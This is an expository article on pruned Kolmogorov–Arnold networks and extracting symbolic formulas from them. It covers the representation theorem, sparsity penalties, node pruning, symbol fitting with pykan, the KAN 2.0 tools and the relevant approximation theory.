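# Pruned Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the extraction of symbolic formulas

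## What Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are and why they are pruned

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network in which each connection has its own adjustable curve instead of the single number used in a standard network. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed the current form of the design with small scientific problems in mind, and named it after the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. A revised version of the paper (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. KANs appeal to scientists because a person can plot a curve and sometimes recognise it. If only a few curves in a trained network matter, and they look like a sine, a square and an exponential, one can write the whole network as a short formula. Getting down to so few curves usually means removing most of the network, which is called pruning.

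The standard network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each node in an MLP multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants but not the nonlinear function. Cybenko (1989) proved that a single internal layer of such nodes, with an S-shaped nonlinear function, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough nodes. This is reassuring for prediction but helps little with explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that an MLP can fit the equation of an ellipse accurately without revealing the equation.

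### The representation theorem

KANs start from a different piece of mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert included in his famous list of problems a conjecture that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be put together from functions of two. Arnold refuted it in the 1950s, and in 1957 Kolmogorov proved something much stronger: continuous functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough to build every continuous function of any number of variables. The formula is

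$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Phi_1(s_1)+\Phi_2(s_2)+\dots+\Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1})$$

where each of the intermediate sums is

$$s_q=\phi_{q,1}(x_1)+\phi_{q,2}(x_2)+\dots+\phi_{q,n}(x_n)$$

Here $f$ is the function to represent and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are its inputs, each between 0 and 1. The index $q$ numbers the intermediate sums, from 1 to $2n+1$, and $p$ numbers the inputs. Each inner function $\phi_{q,p}$ takes the single input $x_p$. For each $q$, the outputs of the $n$ inner functions add up to $s_q$, which is the input to an outer function $\Phi_q$, also of one variable. The sum of the outer functions' outputs is exactly $f$.

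For two inputs, the representation needs ten inner functions and five outer ones. *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) gives the total for $n$ inputs as $(2n+1)(n+1)$. The inner functions depend only on the number of inputs, so only the outer functions change with $f$.

Even multiplication, which seems to combine two variables in a way that addition cannot, can be written using only sums, squares and scaling by a constant: $xy=\tfrac12(x+y)^2-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$.

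### Layers, shapes and edge functions

Drawn as a diagram, Kolmogorov's formula is already a small network, with a function on every connection and plain addition at every node. Liu and colleagues turned it into a reusable part, the KAN layer. A layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs is a matrix of one-variable functions, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Output number $j$ is

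$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{in}}}\phi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

The calculation works like an MLP's multiplication of a vector by a weight matrix, except that each entry in the matrix is a function applied to an input instead of a weight multiplied by it. These functions are the edge functions. A deeper network feeds the outputs of each layer into the next.

A list of the number of nodes in each layer gives the shape of the network. A KAN of shape [2,5,1] has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, and therefore 2×5 + 5×1 = 15 edge functions. Kolmogorov's formula corresponds to the shape [n, 2n+1, 1], which is [2,5,1] for two inputs.

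The product $xy$ fits on a network of shape [2,2,1], small enough to work through by hand. Let the first layer be

$$\begin{pmatrix} x\mapsto x & y\mapsto y\\ x\mapsto x^2 & y\mapsto y^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and take $x=3$ and $y=2$. The top row gives the first hidden node, 3 + 2 = 5. The bottom row gives the second, 9 + 4 = 13. In the last layer, one edge function squares its input and halves it, which turns 5 into 12.5, and the other multiplies its input by −½, which turns 13 into −6.5. The output node adds them and gets 6. When Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on multiplication and pruned it, they were left with a [2,2,1] network of straight lines and parabolas that computes the product through this identity.

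An edge function must start out flexible and take its shape, such as a parabola, during training. Liu and colleagues used B-splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces (normally cubics) joined end to end. A grid divides the range of the input into $G$ intervals, with one piece on each. With $G=5$ on the range from −1 to 1, the pieces meet at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The spline is a weighted sum of $G+k$ fixed bump-shaped functions, where $k$ is the degree of the polynomials, so a cubic spline with $G=5$ has eight adjustable coefficients. Each bump covers only a few neighbouring intervals, so changing one coefficient bends the curve only there.

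A finer grid lets a KAN fit more detail, including noise and chance features of the sample. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on 1,000 points from the function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ while increasing the grid size $G$ in steps from 3 to 1,000. The error on fresh data fell until $G$ was about 50 and then rose.

The complete edge function has one more ingredient:

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_iB_i(x)$$

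The fraction is the SiLU function, a smooth ramp that stays close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The $B_i$ are the bumps, the $c_i$ are their coefficients, and $w_b$ and $w_s$ set the size of the two parts. At the start of training the spline is almost flat, so every edge begins as a scaled SiLU, and the spline gradually bends it. The SiLU term is there to help training. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, networks with a SiLU term (or a straight line in its place) had found the right curves after ten training steps, while networks with the spline alone had not. Any symbolic formula later assigned to an edge describes the sum of both parts.

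The range of the grid also matters for that reader. The values that reach a hidden edge drift during training, so the software keeps stretching the grid to cover them, for example from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3]. Data constrain a curve only over the values that reached its edge.

### The dispute over relevance

The idea of basing neural networks on Kolmogorov's theorem is much older than KANs. Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that the theorem could help explain multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in *Representation Properties of Networks*, a note subtitled "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant". Their longer memo from the same year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989), gave two reasons for this view.

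Their first reason was that the theorem's inner functions are continuous but extremely jagged, while a network that has to generalise from noisy examples needs functions that respond gently to small changes in their input. A better proof cannot remove the jaggedness in general, because Anatoli Vitushkin had shown in 1954 that some functions of several variables cannot be represented exactly using differentiable functions of one variable. Their second reason was that the outer functions depend on $f$ and are at least as complex as $f$ itself. A learning method needs a fixed form with adjustable parameters, which the theorem does not provide.

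A simplified construction by Schmidt-Hieber, which gives up continuity, shows the problem. For the inputs 0.27 and 0.85, the inner functions space out the digits to give 0.2070 and 0.0805. The sum is 0.2875, in which the digits of the two inputs alternate, so both inputs can be recovered from it. An outer function of one variable can then return the value of $f$ for that pair. The inner curves are useless to a reader because they are the same for every $f$, whether it is the law of gravity or a table of random numbers.

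Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that both objections disappear if a close approximation is enough. The jagged functions are limits of smoother ones, which can be used in their place. Her version uses staircase-like functions, which an ordinary MLP can produce. Their steps divide the input space into small boxes separated by narrow gaps, and the outer function assigns to each box a value of $f$ from inside it. A single grid of boxes fails for points that land in a gap, so the construction uses several shifted copies. Each of a point's $n$ coordinates can fall into a gap in at most one copy, so at least $n+1$ of $2n+1$ copies have the point inside a box. This is why the number $2n+1$ appears in the theorem.

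This resolves the problem for approximation, but it does little to help anyone recognise the curves, because a staircase that encodes box numbers is hardly more readable than a fractal.

Most earlier attempts kept the theorem's two layers and middle width of $2n+1$. Liu and colleagues allowed any width and depth, and trained the network with the usual gradient methods. They assumed that most functions in science are smooth and consist of simple steps, so that a network of the right depth can represent them with smooth curves. The layout of KANs comes from Kolmogorov's theorem, but Liu and colleagues knew of no version that covers deeper networks, so his proof does not guarantee that a deep KAN will have sensible curves.

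Liu and colleagues illustrated how extra layers can allow smoother curves with a function of four variables, $\exp\big(\tfrac12(\sin \pi u+\sin \pi v)\big)$, where $u$ is the sum of the squares of the first two inputs and $v$ the sum of the squares of the other two. They fitted it with a three-layer KAN of shape [4,2,1,1] and a two-layer KAN of shape [4,9,1], the shape that the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem prescribes for four inputs. The three-layer network learned smooth curves. The two-layer network had wildly oscillating curves on some edges, a larger error, and a gap between training and test performance that grew as the grid became finer. Because this is a single example, chosen for its known smooth three-layer form, it cannot show how often extra layers would give smooth curves on real data. It does show that a network with too few layers may have no recognisable curves on its edges, however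 good the plots.

### Why pruning comes before reading

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression finds the best coefficients for an equation whose form is fixed in advance, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression looks for the form as well. Programs such as PySR and gplearn use genetic algorithms, which maintain a population of candidate formulas, alter and recombine them, and keep the best. Other methods rely on neural networks, reinforcement learning or regularities typical of physics.

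In a KAN, gradient descent shapes the curves first, and the user chooses symbols for them afterwards. Liu and colleagues argue that this is more forgiving than a conventional symbolic search, because a failed search gives the user little useful information, whereas a partly successful KAN still has curves to inspect. A KAN can also fit a function that is missing from the user's list of symbols. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Bessel function, an oscillating function common in wave physics, which a spline can trace. Their argument is more about convenience than success rates, and they concede that standard symbolic-regression benchmarks do not favour KANs.

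None of this helps much while the network is dense. The function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ needs only three curves on a [2,1,1] network: a sine, a square and an exponential. A [2,5,1] network has fifteen. When Liu and colleagues trained one without a sparsity penalty (an extra term in the training loss that pushes edge functions towards zero), all five hidden nodes stayed active, and some were nearly copies of each other. A weak penalty left two active nodes, identical except for a minus sign. A penalty a hundred times stronger left only one active node.

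Besides cluttering the network, duplicate nodes can obscure the true formula. Suppose two hidden nodes both compute $s=\sin(\pi x)+y^2$. The two curves leading from them to the output must add up to $e^s$, but the data do not determine how it is split. One could be $s^3$ and the other $e^s-s^3$. Both curves would look tidy when plotted and the prediction would be perfect, but a person naming the curves one at a time would find a cubic that is not in the true formula.

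Large KANs are even harder to interpret. One that Liu and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had the shape [784,100,10], which gives it 79,400 edge functions. An MLP of that shape has 79,400 weights, and plots of that many functions are no easier to understand than the weights. If anything, they are harder, because each connection holds a whole curve instead of a single number. Any advantage a KAN has for a reader appears only when few edges are left.

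So the usual order is to train with a sparsity penalty, prune, and only then replace the remaining curves with named functions. Liu and colleagues describe pruned KANs as "much more interpretable" than unpruned ones. They support this with worked examples, which are persuasive for very small networks, but they did not measure how well people understand either kind.

### Three claims about an extracted formula

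A researcher who presents a formula from a pruned KAN may be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the curves are visible, that the formula predicts well, or that the formula is the right one.

The architecture guarantees that the curves can be seen, but seeing a curve is not enough to know what it means. A [2,2,1] network can multiply exactly using either the identity in the hand calculation above or $xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$. The first method puts two parabolas in the first layer, while the second uses only straight lines there. Doubling $x$ doubles the product, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the parabola on the $x$ edge that the output depends on the square of $x$.

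An accurate formula predicts well on data not used to fit it. This is easy to check, but only over the range of the test data. A correct formula is algebraically equivalent to the one that generated the data, which is what "exact recovery" means in this literature. A formula can be accurate over the tested range without being correct. For example, the polynomial $x-x^3/6$ differs from $\sin x$ by less than 0.0003 between −0.5 and 0.5, where a little measurement noise would make them indistinguishable. At $x=3$, however, the sine is about 0.14 and the polynomial is −1.5.

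When researchers generate the data from a formula they chose, they can check directly whether the extracted formula matches it exactly. In a real scientific problem they don't know the true formula, so they need evidence other than a good fit to argue that the extracted one is correct. This could be a derivation from known principles or successful predictions well outside the range of the training data.

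## The standard procedure from trained network to formula

Liu and colleagues extract a formula from a KAN in five steps. They train the network with a sparsity penalty, prune it, match each surviving curve to a named function, retrain the constants and print the result. Their software package, pykan, has a command for each step. Its tutorial, *Hello, KAN!*, adds a sixth step, refitting the pruned network before matching its curves to functions.

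The usual demonstration uses the function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. A user who did not know that a [2,1,1] network is enough would have to start from a larger one, such as [2,5,1]. In the tutorial, getting from the larger network to the correct formula took 120 training steps and less than half a minute. A person makes several choices during the process, and some of them largely determine the formula.

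### Choosing the starting network

The user first picks a shape and a grid size. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a larger network than necessary, then using the penalty and pruning to cut it down. The package's download page, *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, advises starting with a small shape, a small grid, little data and no penalty.

A network with too few layers can end up with wildly oscillating curves, as the four-variable example showed. Too many layers can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues fitted the demonstration function, which needs two layers of edges, with three and four. When they used a straight line in place of the SiLU term, the surplus edges turned into near-copies of their input, which a reader can ignore. With the default SiLU term, the network could keep a complicated structure even under a sparsity penalty. If the grid is very coarse, each curve is too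 stiff to fit the required shape alone, and the network combines several curves in place of one.

### The sparsity penalty

A common way to make an MLP sparse is to penalise the absolute size of its weights. An edge in a KAN has no single weight, so Liu and colleagues measure the size of an edge function by its average absolute output over the data:

$$|\phi|_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left|\phi(x^{(s)})\right|$$

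This is the L1 norm of the edge function, where $N$ is the number of data points and $x^{(s)}$ is the value that reaches the edge for data point $s$. The norm of a layer, $|\Phi|_1$, is the sum of the norms of its edges.

Penalising that sum shrinks the curves, but it does nothing to concentrate activity on a few of them. Two edges with norms 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 1, and so do two edges with norms 0.9 and 0.1, although the second pair is much closer to being a single edge. Liu and colleagues therefore add an entropy term, which depends on how evenly a layer divides its activity:

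$$S(\Phi)=-\sum_{i,j}p_{j,i}\ln p_{j,i},\qquad p_{j,i}=\frac{|\phi_{j,i}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}$$

Each $p_{j,i}$ is one edge's share of the layer's total. The entropy is $-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.5\ln 0.5)=0.693$ for the even pair and $-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.325$ for the uneven pair. Entropy would be zero if one edge accounted for the whole total, and 2.303 if all ten edges in the first layer of a [2,5,1] network were equally active.

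The quantity that training minimises is

$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\left(\mu_1\sum_l|\Phi_l|_1+\mu_2\sum_l S(\Phi_l)\right)$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, the sums run over the layers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ weight the two terms, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The two terms do different work. Halving every curve in a layer halves its L1 norm but leaves its entropy unchanged, because the shares stay the same. When Liu and colleagues left the entropy term out on the demonstration function, many duplicate curves survived.

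The user has to choose $\lambda$ without a rule for finding the right value. A penalty that is too weak leaves duplicates, while one that is too strong distorts curves the network needs, because even the correct [2,1,1] solution has two active curves in its first layer and therefore positive entropy there. In the *Hello, KAN!* run, the penalty at the end of the first stage was about 0.2 (0.01 times a weighted sum of 20.5), and the prediction error was 0.157. At that point the network did not yet fit the data well.

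The user judges the result from a plot in which each curve has opacity $\tanh(3|\phi|_1)$, where $|\phi|_1$ is the curve's norm. A curve with a norm of 0.5 is therefore about 90% opaque, and one with a norm of 0.01 is almost invisible.

### Pruning whole nodes

Liu and colleagues prune nodes instead of single edges. They give each hidden node an incoming score, which is the norm of the largest curve leading into it, and an outgoing score, which is the norm of the largest curve leading out. Let $\phi_{l,j,i}$ be the edge function from node $i$ in layer $l$ to node $j$ in layer $l+1$, with the inputs as layer 0. In a [2,5,1] network, the incoming score of the third hidden node is then the larger of $|\phi_{0,3,1}|_1$ and $|\phi_{0,3,2}|_1$, and its outgoing score is $|\phi_{1,1,3}|_1$.

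The general equation for these scores in the ICLR paper has different subscripts, apparently by mistake. Under the paper's definition of $\phi_{l,j,i}$, the printed outgoing score uses edges from one layer too far ahead, which don't exist for the hidden layer of a [2,5,1] network. The printed incoming score has two subscripts swapped.

A node stays only if both scores exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. Suppose the curves into a hidden node have norms of 0.6 and 0.3, and the one curve out of it has a norm of 0.004. Its incoming score is 0.6 and its outgoing score is 0.004, so pruning removes the node and its three edges. In the demonstration, four of the five hidden nodes fail the test, which leaves a [2,1,1] network.

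Pruning by node keeps every edge between two surviving nodes, however weak, unless the user deletes it by hand.

The threshold also poses a problem because values inside a network have no natural scale. If every curve leading into a hidden node is divided by 100, and the next curve first multiplies its input by 100, the network's output stays the same, but the node's incoming score becomes 100 times smaller and may fall below 0.01. The L1 penalty encourages this shrinkage. Keeping the default threshold is therefore still a decision, which users can check by comparing the network's error before and after pruning. Other methods replace the threshold with learned gates or with Shapley values, which measure each part's contribution.

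### Refitting before naming

After pruning, the tutorial trains the small network for another 50 steps without the penalty. The error falls from 0.157 to 0.0047.

Refitting also affects which functions are matched to the edges. *[KAN] Github Examples* (2024), one user's notes on rerunning the tutorial, shows the matches found immediately after pruning. For the edge that should be an exponential, the best match was a Gaussian (a bell curve), with a score of 0.94 out of 1. The hyperbolic tangent, sigmoid, arctangent and absolute value came next, so the exponential was not in the top five. The penalised network had the right layout, but its last curve did not yet have the right shape. In *Hello, KAN!*, where the refit came first, the exponential scored 0.999999 on that edge.

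Users can sharpen the curves further by refining the grid. The software fits a new spline on a finer grid to each existing spline by least squares, and training continues from there. Starting on a fine grid is less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained for 200 steps at $G=20$ got stuck at a poor solution, while one trained for 50 steps each at $G=3$, 5, 10 and 20 did not. In *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Seow (2026) also prunes first, then refines the grid before assigning symbols.

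### Matching curves to named functions

Even in a perfectly trained network, the curve on an edge is rarely a plain sine or exponential, because later curves can compensate for scaling and shifts in earlier ones. For example, if the hidden node in the demonstration holds $h=\tfrac12(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)-0.2$ instead of $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$, the last curve can compute $e^{2h+0.4}$ instead of $e^h$. The output is the same in both cases, so fitting it correctly does not favor the simpler curves.

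Symbol fitting therefore allows for a shift and a scaling on both sides of the function. If $x$ now stands for the value entering an edge and $y$ for the value leaving it, the software looks for constants such that

$$y\approx c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

In this example, the sine edge would have $a=\pi$, $b=0$, $c=\tfrac12$ and $d=-0.2$ (if that edge accounts for the whole shift). The exponential edge would have $a=2$, $b=0.4$, $c=1$ and $d=0$.

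The software first runs the data through the network and records the pairs $(x,y)$ at the edge. For each candidate function $f$ it tries a grid of values for $a$ and $b$, by default between −10 and 10. Once $a$ and $b$ are fixed, $f(ax+b)$ is just a column of numbers and $y$ depends on it linearly, so ordinary linear regression gives the best $c$ and $d$ at once. This leaves only two constants to search for instead of four. The software then repeats the search to improve the best $a$ and $b$. The measure of fit is

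$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y$ is the fitted value and $\bar y$ the mean of $y$. A perfect match scores 1, and a fit no better than a flat line scores 0.

The candidate functions come from the operator library, a list that the user can edit. The user can identify a curve by eye, ask for the five best matches, or let the software give every edge its top match. The automatic option, edge-by-edge fitting, matches each curve separately without checking how the replacement affects the network's output, which is one reason its results can be unstable. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025) instead makes the choice of symbols part of training.

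Automatic fitting also assigns library functions to curves that none of them match. In mlsquare's *KAN PDE Solver*, a course notebook, the software labelled the last edge of a four-layer network a straight line with an $R^2$ of 0.06, and then assembled a formula. The finished formula does not show how badly that edge fits.

The search range can also exclude the best constant. *Example 6*, a pykan tutorial on differential equations, shows a repeated warning that the best value lies at the boundary of the search, so a better one may lie outside it. The tutorial sets the symbols by hand and calls the step "quite sensitive" to the settings.

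### How the library affects the answer

The package's reference manual, *kan package*, runs the demonstration twice with different libraries. Both runs prune the network and then fit symbols without a refit in between. With the full default library, the software selects a sine, a hyperbolic cosine and an arctangent. With only the exponential, sine and square in the library, it selects the correct function on every edge.

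The wrong functions had higher $R^2$ scores than the correct ones, so a user who relied on $R^2$ alone would have picked the wrong formula. The hyperbolic cosine scored 0.9978 on an edge where the correct function, the square, scored 0.9963. The arctangent scored 0.9997 where the correct function, the exponential, scored 0.9980.

The hyperbolic cosine can match any parabola almost perfectly. With $a=0.1$, $b=0$, $c=200$ and $d=-200$, the expression $c\cosh(ax+b)+d$ is $x^2$ plus roughly $0.0008x^4$, so it differs from a parabola by less than 0.001 between −1 and 1. Smaller values of $a$ bring it closer still. The hyperbolic cosine can also bend a little to follow flaws in the learned curve, so the square can hardly ever fit visibly better. Newer versions of the software print a complexity score beside $R^2$, and the output in mlsquare gives a straight line a complexity of 1 and a sine a complexity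 of 2.

The library in *Hello, KAN!* contains ten functions: $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$, $x^4$, exp, log, square root, tanh, sine and absolute value. It omits the hyperbolic cosine, arctangent and Gaussian, which ranked first in the runs that went wrong. All three correct symbols scored above 0.99998 in the tutorial, so the refit clearly helped, but the tutorial cannot show whether the refit would have been enough with the full library.

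Sometimes only outside knowledge can settle the choice. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up paper, includes a test on the kinetic energy of a very fast particle, $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}-1$, where $v$ is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This is one function inside another, so no single entry in the library matched the learned curve. The researchers trained a separate [1,1,1] KAN on that curve, fixed its first function as a square, and asked for suggestions for the second. The true function, $x^{-1/2}$, was among the top five, but $x^{1/2}$ had a slightly higher $R^2$. The square root can be ruled out because it stays finite as the particle approaches the speed of light, while kinetic energy must grow without limit.

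### Retraining the constants and printing the formula

Once a symbol has replaced the spline on every edge, each edge has only the constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ left to train, so three edges have twelve. In *Hello, KAN!*, another 50 training steps reduced the error from about 0.005 to $2\times10^{-10}$.

Liu and colleagues treat the formula as correct when its error falls to machine precision, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. This is good evidence in this demonstration, because the data contain no noise and an unsuitable function would normally leave an error that no choice of constants could remove. The test does not work on measured data, because the error levels off at the size of the noise even when the formula is correct.

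A computer-algebra program then combines the pieces and prints

$$1.0\,e^{1.0x_2^2+1.0\sin(3.14x_1)}$$

with $x_1$ for $x$ and $x_2$ for $y$. It is still up to the reader to recognise 3.14 as $\pi$.

A printed formula can match the original function without looking like it. The demonstration for CoxKAN, a KAN package for survival data, uses the known function $\tanh(5x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$ and extracts $\tanh(4.4x_1)-\sin(6.3x_2+9.4)$. The sine term is correct apart from rounding, because 6.3 is about $2\pi$, 9.4 is about $3\pi$, and shifting a sine by $3\pi$ reverses its sign, which cancels the minus. The 4.4 in place of 5 is a real error. In *Example 6*, the output includes a sine shifted by 7.85398, which is $5\pi/2$ and turns the sine into a cosine. Anyone checking for exact recovery has to simplify the formula before comparing it with the original.

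### What the user decides

Liu and colleagues describe the simplification tools as buttons, and the user decides which to click next. In their demonstration, a hypothetical user, Alice, names the three curves by looking at the plot. In the tutorial, the software does the naming, but a person still chose the settings. The defaults below come from the version of pykan that *kan package* documents.

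| Decision | Liu and colleagues | Package default | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0.01 or 0.001 in tests with pruning | 0 | 0.01 |
| Entropy weight $\mu_2$ | usually 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Pruning threshold | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Operator library | the user's own list | full built-in list | ten functions |
| Symbol for each edge | by eye or from suggestions | highest $R^2$ | highest $R^2$ |

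The package sets $\lambda$ to zero by default, which turns off the sparsity penalty, so users who keep the default should expect a dense network. The tutorial's entropy weight is ten times the paper's usual value. The tutorial's settings suit a function whose formula was already known. On a new problem, the user has to find suitable settings by trial and error, usually by adjusting them until the plot looks simple.

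### Better importance scores in KAN 2.0

*KAN 2.0* keeps this procedure but adds tools around it. One addition replaces the L1 norm as the measure of importance. A curve can be large and still have no effect, if everything after it in the network is close to zero. The new attribution score takes this into account by working backwards from the output. Each output node starts with a score of 1. The score of an edge is then

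$$B=A\cdot\frac{E}{N}$$

where $A$ is the score of the node that the edge feeds, $E$ is the standard deviation of the edge's output over the data, and $N$ is the standard deviation of the value at that node. The score of an earlier node is the sum of the scores of the edges leaving it.

If two edges with standard deviations of 3 and 4 feed an output node with a standard deviation of 5, their scores are 0.6 and 0.8. Shrinking every value at the node by a factor of 100 leaves these ratios unchanged, so the score avoids the scaling problem that affects the L1 threshold. An edge that leads to a node with a score of zero also gets a score of zero, however large its curve.

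On the demonstration function, many first-layer edges that did not contribute to the output looked active under the L1 norm but not under the attribution score. *KAN 2.0* also tests $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, in which all four inputs matter equally. The L1 norm ranked $x_3$ and $x_4$ above the other two, while the attribution score ranked all four equally. The software can also use the score to discard whole inputs, which the older pruning command could not do. If only five of a hundred inputs mattered, a user would discard the other 95 before trying to interpret any curves.

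### Multiplication nodes

An ordinary KAN has to build a product from squares or logarithms, and the reader has to recognise the result as a product. *KAN 2.0* adds nodes that multiply. Some of a layer's sums still pass directly to the next layer, while others go in pairs to a multiplication node, which passes on their product. These nodes have no adjustable parameters, so the sparsity penalty works as before.

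A network with this option, trained on $xy$, used one multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines. Symbol fitting then needs only $x$ from the library, and the reader no longer has to work out which algebraic identity a set of parabolas represents. However, the user also has to choose how many multiplication nodes each layer should have.

### Compiling a formula into a network

The compiler, kanpiler, works in the opposite direction from extraction. It parses a formula into a tree of operations, adds edges that copy their input until every variable enters at the first layer, and merges repeated variables. The resulting KAN computes the formula exactly. The compiler handled all 120 equations in a test set drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

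A scientist can compile an approximate law into a network and start training from that instead of from a random network. The compiled network has no spare edges, so the scientist first widens or deepens it with curves set to zero, then moves those curves slightly away from zero so that training can change them. After training and pruning, the extracted formula should be the original law plus corrections.

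*KAN 2.0* reports a case in which this backfired. The researchers generated data from a known law for a rubber-like material. One component of the stress was

$$0.42\,(F_{11}F_{21}+F_{12}F_{22}+F_{13}F_{23})$$

where the $F$ values describe how the material deforms. For small deformations this is close to $0.42(F_{12}+F_{21})$. When they compiled that approximation and trained from it, the final formula kept the approximation and added a few correction terms. Its loss was $7\times10^{-3}$, against about $10^{-2}$ for the approximation alone. From a random start, the same procedure found the true law with a loss of $6\times10^{-9}$. The researchers suspect that the approximation sits near a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. They warn against extending the result to larger problems, where a rough starting point may be better than none.

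For another stress component, starting from the compiled network did lead to the true law, but the researchers had first added the determinant of the deformation matrix as an input. Without it, the loss had levelled off at $6\times10^{-3}$.

### Finding the structure before the symbols

Before any curve is matched to a symbolic function, the tree converter uses derivatives to check how the variables group together. If a function is a sum $g(x)+h(y)$, changing $y$ doesn't affect the slope in the $x$ direction, so the mixed second derivative $\partial^2f/\partial x\,\partial y$ is zero everywhere. If the function is a product, the same test works on the logarithm of its absolute value. Related tests detect a function of a sum, $F(g(x)+h(y))$, and groups of variables that affect the output only through a single combined quantity, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in $(x_1^2+x_2^2)x_3$. Applying the tests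 to larger and larger groups gives a tree.

The user can then build a second network with that structure, train it, and fit symbols to its curves. For the magnetic-force formula $qvB/m$, the converter detects that each of the four variables contributes a separate factor, so the user has four one-variable curves to fit with symbols.

Knowing a function's structure does not always make its curves easier to name. The logarithm of the demonstration function is $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$, so the function passes the test for a product and can be written as $e^{\sin(\pi x)}\cdot e^{y^2}$. But a network built around this product would have two curves that match no single entry in the tutorial's library. The original layout, with a sum inside an exponential, is easier to read.

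The converter needs only a function's output and derivatives, so it doesn't require curves on the network's edges and also works on MLPs. In the two examples in *KAN 2.0*, KANs and MLPs both led to the correct tree after enough training.

Its weakness is that training fits a network's values but not its second derivatives. Adding $0.001\sin(x/0.001)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but can change its second derivative by as much as 1,000. *KAN 2.0* describes such extreme cases as unlikely in practice, but notes that the tree can depend on the random seed and on the threshold for counting a derivative as zero.

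The software also saves a copy of the network after each change, so a user can go back and make a different choice. The paper's example is the relativistic mass formula, $m_0/\sqrt{1-(v/c)^2}$, with two extra inputs that physicists often use: $\beta=v/c$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$. The first trained network used both. The researchers removed $\gamma$, retrained, and got a test error of $6.5\times10^{-4}$. They then went back, removed $\beta$ instead, and got $2.0\times10^{-6}$. Both versions had two active edges, so the lower error was a fair reason to keep $\gamma$, and the formula does simplify to $m_0\gamma$.

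## What mathematics says about reading meaning from edge functions

A user who names the curves in a pruned KAN makes two assumptions. The first is that a network of that shape can represent the function with smooth curves. The curves must be smooth because jagged ones match nothing in an operator library. The second is that the function determines those curves. If many different sets of curves produce the same output, training has found only one of them.

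### The approximation theorem

Liu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of a KAN whose edge functions are splines. Suppose that $f$ is exactly equal to a KAN of some shape in which every edge function has $k+1$ continuous derivatives. Then there is a constant $C$ such that, for every grid size $G$, splines of degree $k$ can replace the edge functions to give a network $f_G$ with

$$\|f-f_G\|_{C^m}\le C\,G^{-k-1+m},\qquad 0\le m\le k$$

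The left-hand side is the largest error over the input range, counting errors in the value of $f$ and in its derivatives up to order $m$. For the value alone ($m=0$), cubic splines ($k=3$) give a bound of $C\,G^{-4}$, so doubling the number of grid intervals divides the bound by 16. If second derivatives must also be accurate ($m=2$), doubling the grid divides the bound by only 4.

The proof replaces the exact curves with splines one layer at a time. Each replacement adds an error of at most a constant times $G^{-k-1+m}$, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total error is also at most a constant times $G^{-k-1+m}$.

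The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, because the splines only approximate curves of one variable. A grid over all $n$ inputs would need $G^n$ cells. The number of inputs can still affect $C$, which depends on the width and depth of the network and on how sharply its curves bend. For cubic splines, the fourth derivative matters most. The fourth derivative of $\sin(10x)$ is up to 10,000 times as large as that of $\sin x$, so approximating $\sin(10x)$ to the same accuracy takes a grid ten times finer.

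Liu and colleagues checked the exponent on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ with a [2,1,1] network. The root-mean-square error fell roughly as $G^{-3}$, more slowly than the theorem allows. A few points, probably near the edges of the input range, had much larger errors. The median error fell at a rate closer to $G^{-4}$.

The theorem assumes that a smooth representation of the given shape exists, which Liu and colleagues call a strong assumption. It does not show that a particular function has one, or that training will find it. It also bounds only the error of the whole network, not the difference between a learned curve and a true one.

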